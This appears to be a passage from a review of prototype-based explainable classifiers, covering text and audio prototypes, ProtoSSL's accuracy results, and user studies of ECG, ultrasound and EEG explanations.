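A text classifier can use whole training sentences as prototypes and show the ones that best match a new sentence. Vamshi and Yang mention Proto-LM, a 2023 design that builds prototypes into large language models.

Sentences are easy to display, but it is often hard to tell why a network matches two of them. Suppose a film-review classifier matches "The jokes fall flat" with "The plot never gets going". The network may have responded to their negative opinion, their length or their mention of a part of the film. Photographs at least let viewers compare colours and shapes directly. Garg and colleagues' annotators did well with word clouds, but a word cloud collects many words, so their success doesn't show that people could guess a model's prediction from a single matching sentence.

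In audio, a prototype can be a short excerpt of a recording or a patch of its spectrogram. A spectrogram is a picture of sound that shows time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and loudness as brightness. A rising whistle appears as an upward-sloping line. Song and colleagues cite AudioProtoPNet, a bird-sound classifier from 2025, as evidence that prototype networks can work with audio.

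ProtoSSL had mixed results on three audio tasks. In classifying city noises such as sirens, it reached 82.0% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 75.6% for a prototype network trained only on that task. A network that had first learned its prototypes from labelled sounds reached 84.0%, probably because its labels already included nearly all the noises. In classifying emotions in speech, ProtoSSL reached 59.1%, compared with 60.6% for the network trained only on that task. The students in the study judged only ECGs, so it did not test whether listeners would find the audio matches convincing.

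### Why some users might benefit more

Medical students learn to recognise certain heart conditions by the shape of the trace, and ProtoSSL's excerpts fit that training. Sonographers normally estimate the age of a pregnancy by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart. They are experts in ultrasound, but they don't share a mental picture of what a head looks like at 30 weeks. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations were harder to use because they didn't match the way sonographers normally work. Their participants had also never used heat maps to analyse images. Age changes gradually, too, so heads from adjacent age ranges look much more alike than traces from two distinct heart conditions.

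People can disagree about how to classify a case even when the classes have names. In the EEG data, two expert raters gave the same label only 52% of the time on average. The participants in that study weren't EEG experts, so a labelled recording may have worked for them like a textbook example. An expert who disagreed with the label might find the recording less useful.

How quickly a person can compare the cases probably matters too. One second of an ECG or a view of a racetrack fits on a screen, and anyone can see that a red obstacle is missing from the prototypes. Participants in the EEG study took 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 seconds without it. Sounds may take longer, because a person has to play them one after another or know how to read a spectrogram.

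But the studies also measured different things, which could explain much of the contrast. The medical students judged whether the examples looked right, while Nicolson and colleagues checked the sonographers' estimates against the true age. Davoodi and colleagues' participants often approved of prototypes whose matches they didn't find similar, so approval can be a poor guide to usefulness. The sonographers might have approved of the ultrasound prototypes if asked, and ProtoSSL's prototypes might not improve anyone's diagnoses. Repeating Nicolson and colleagues' three rounds with ECGs, with the rounds in random order and some of the predictions wrong, would show whether heartbeats make better prototypes or the ECG test was just easier.
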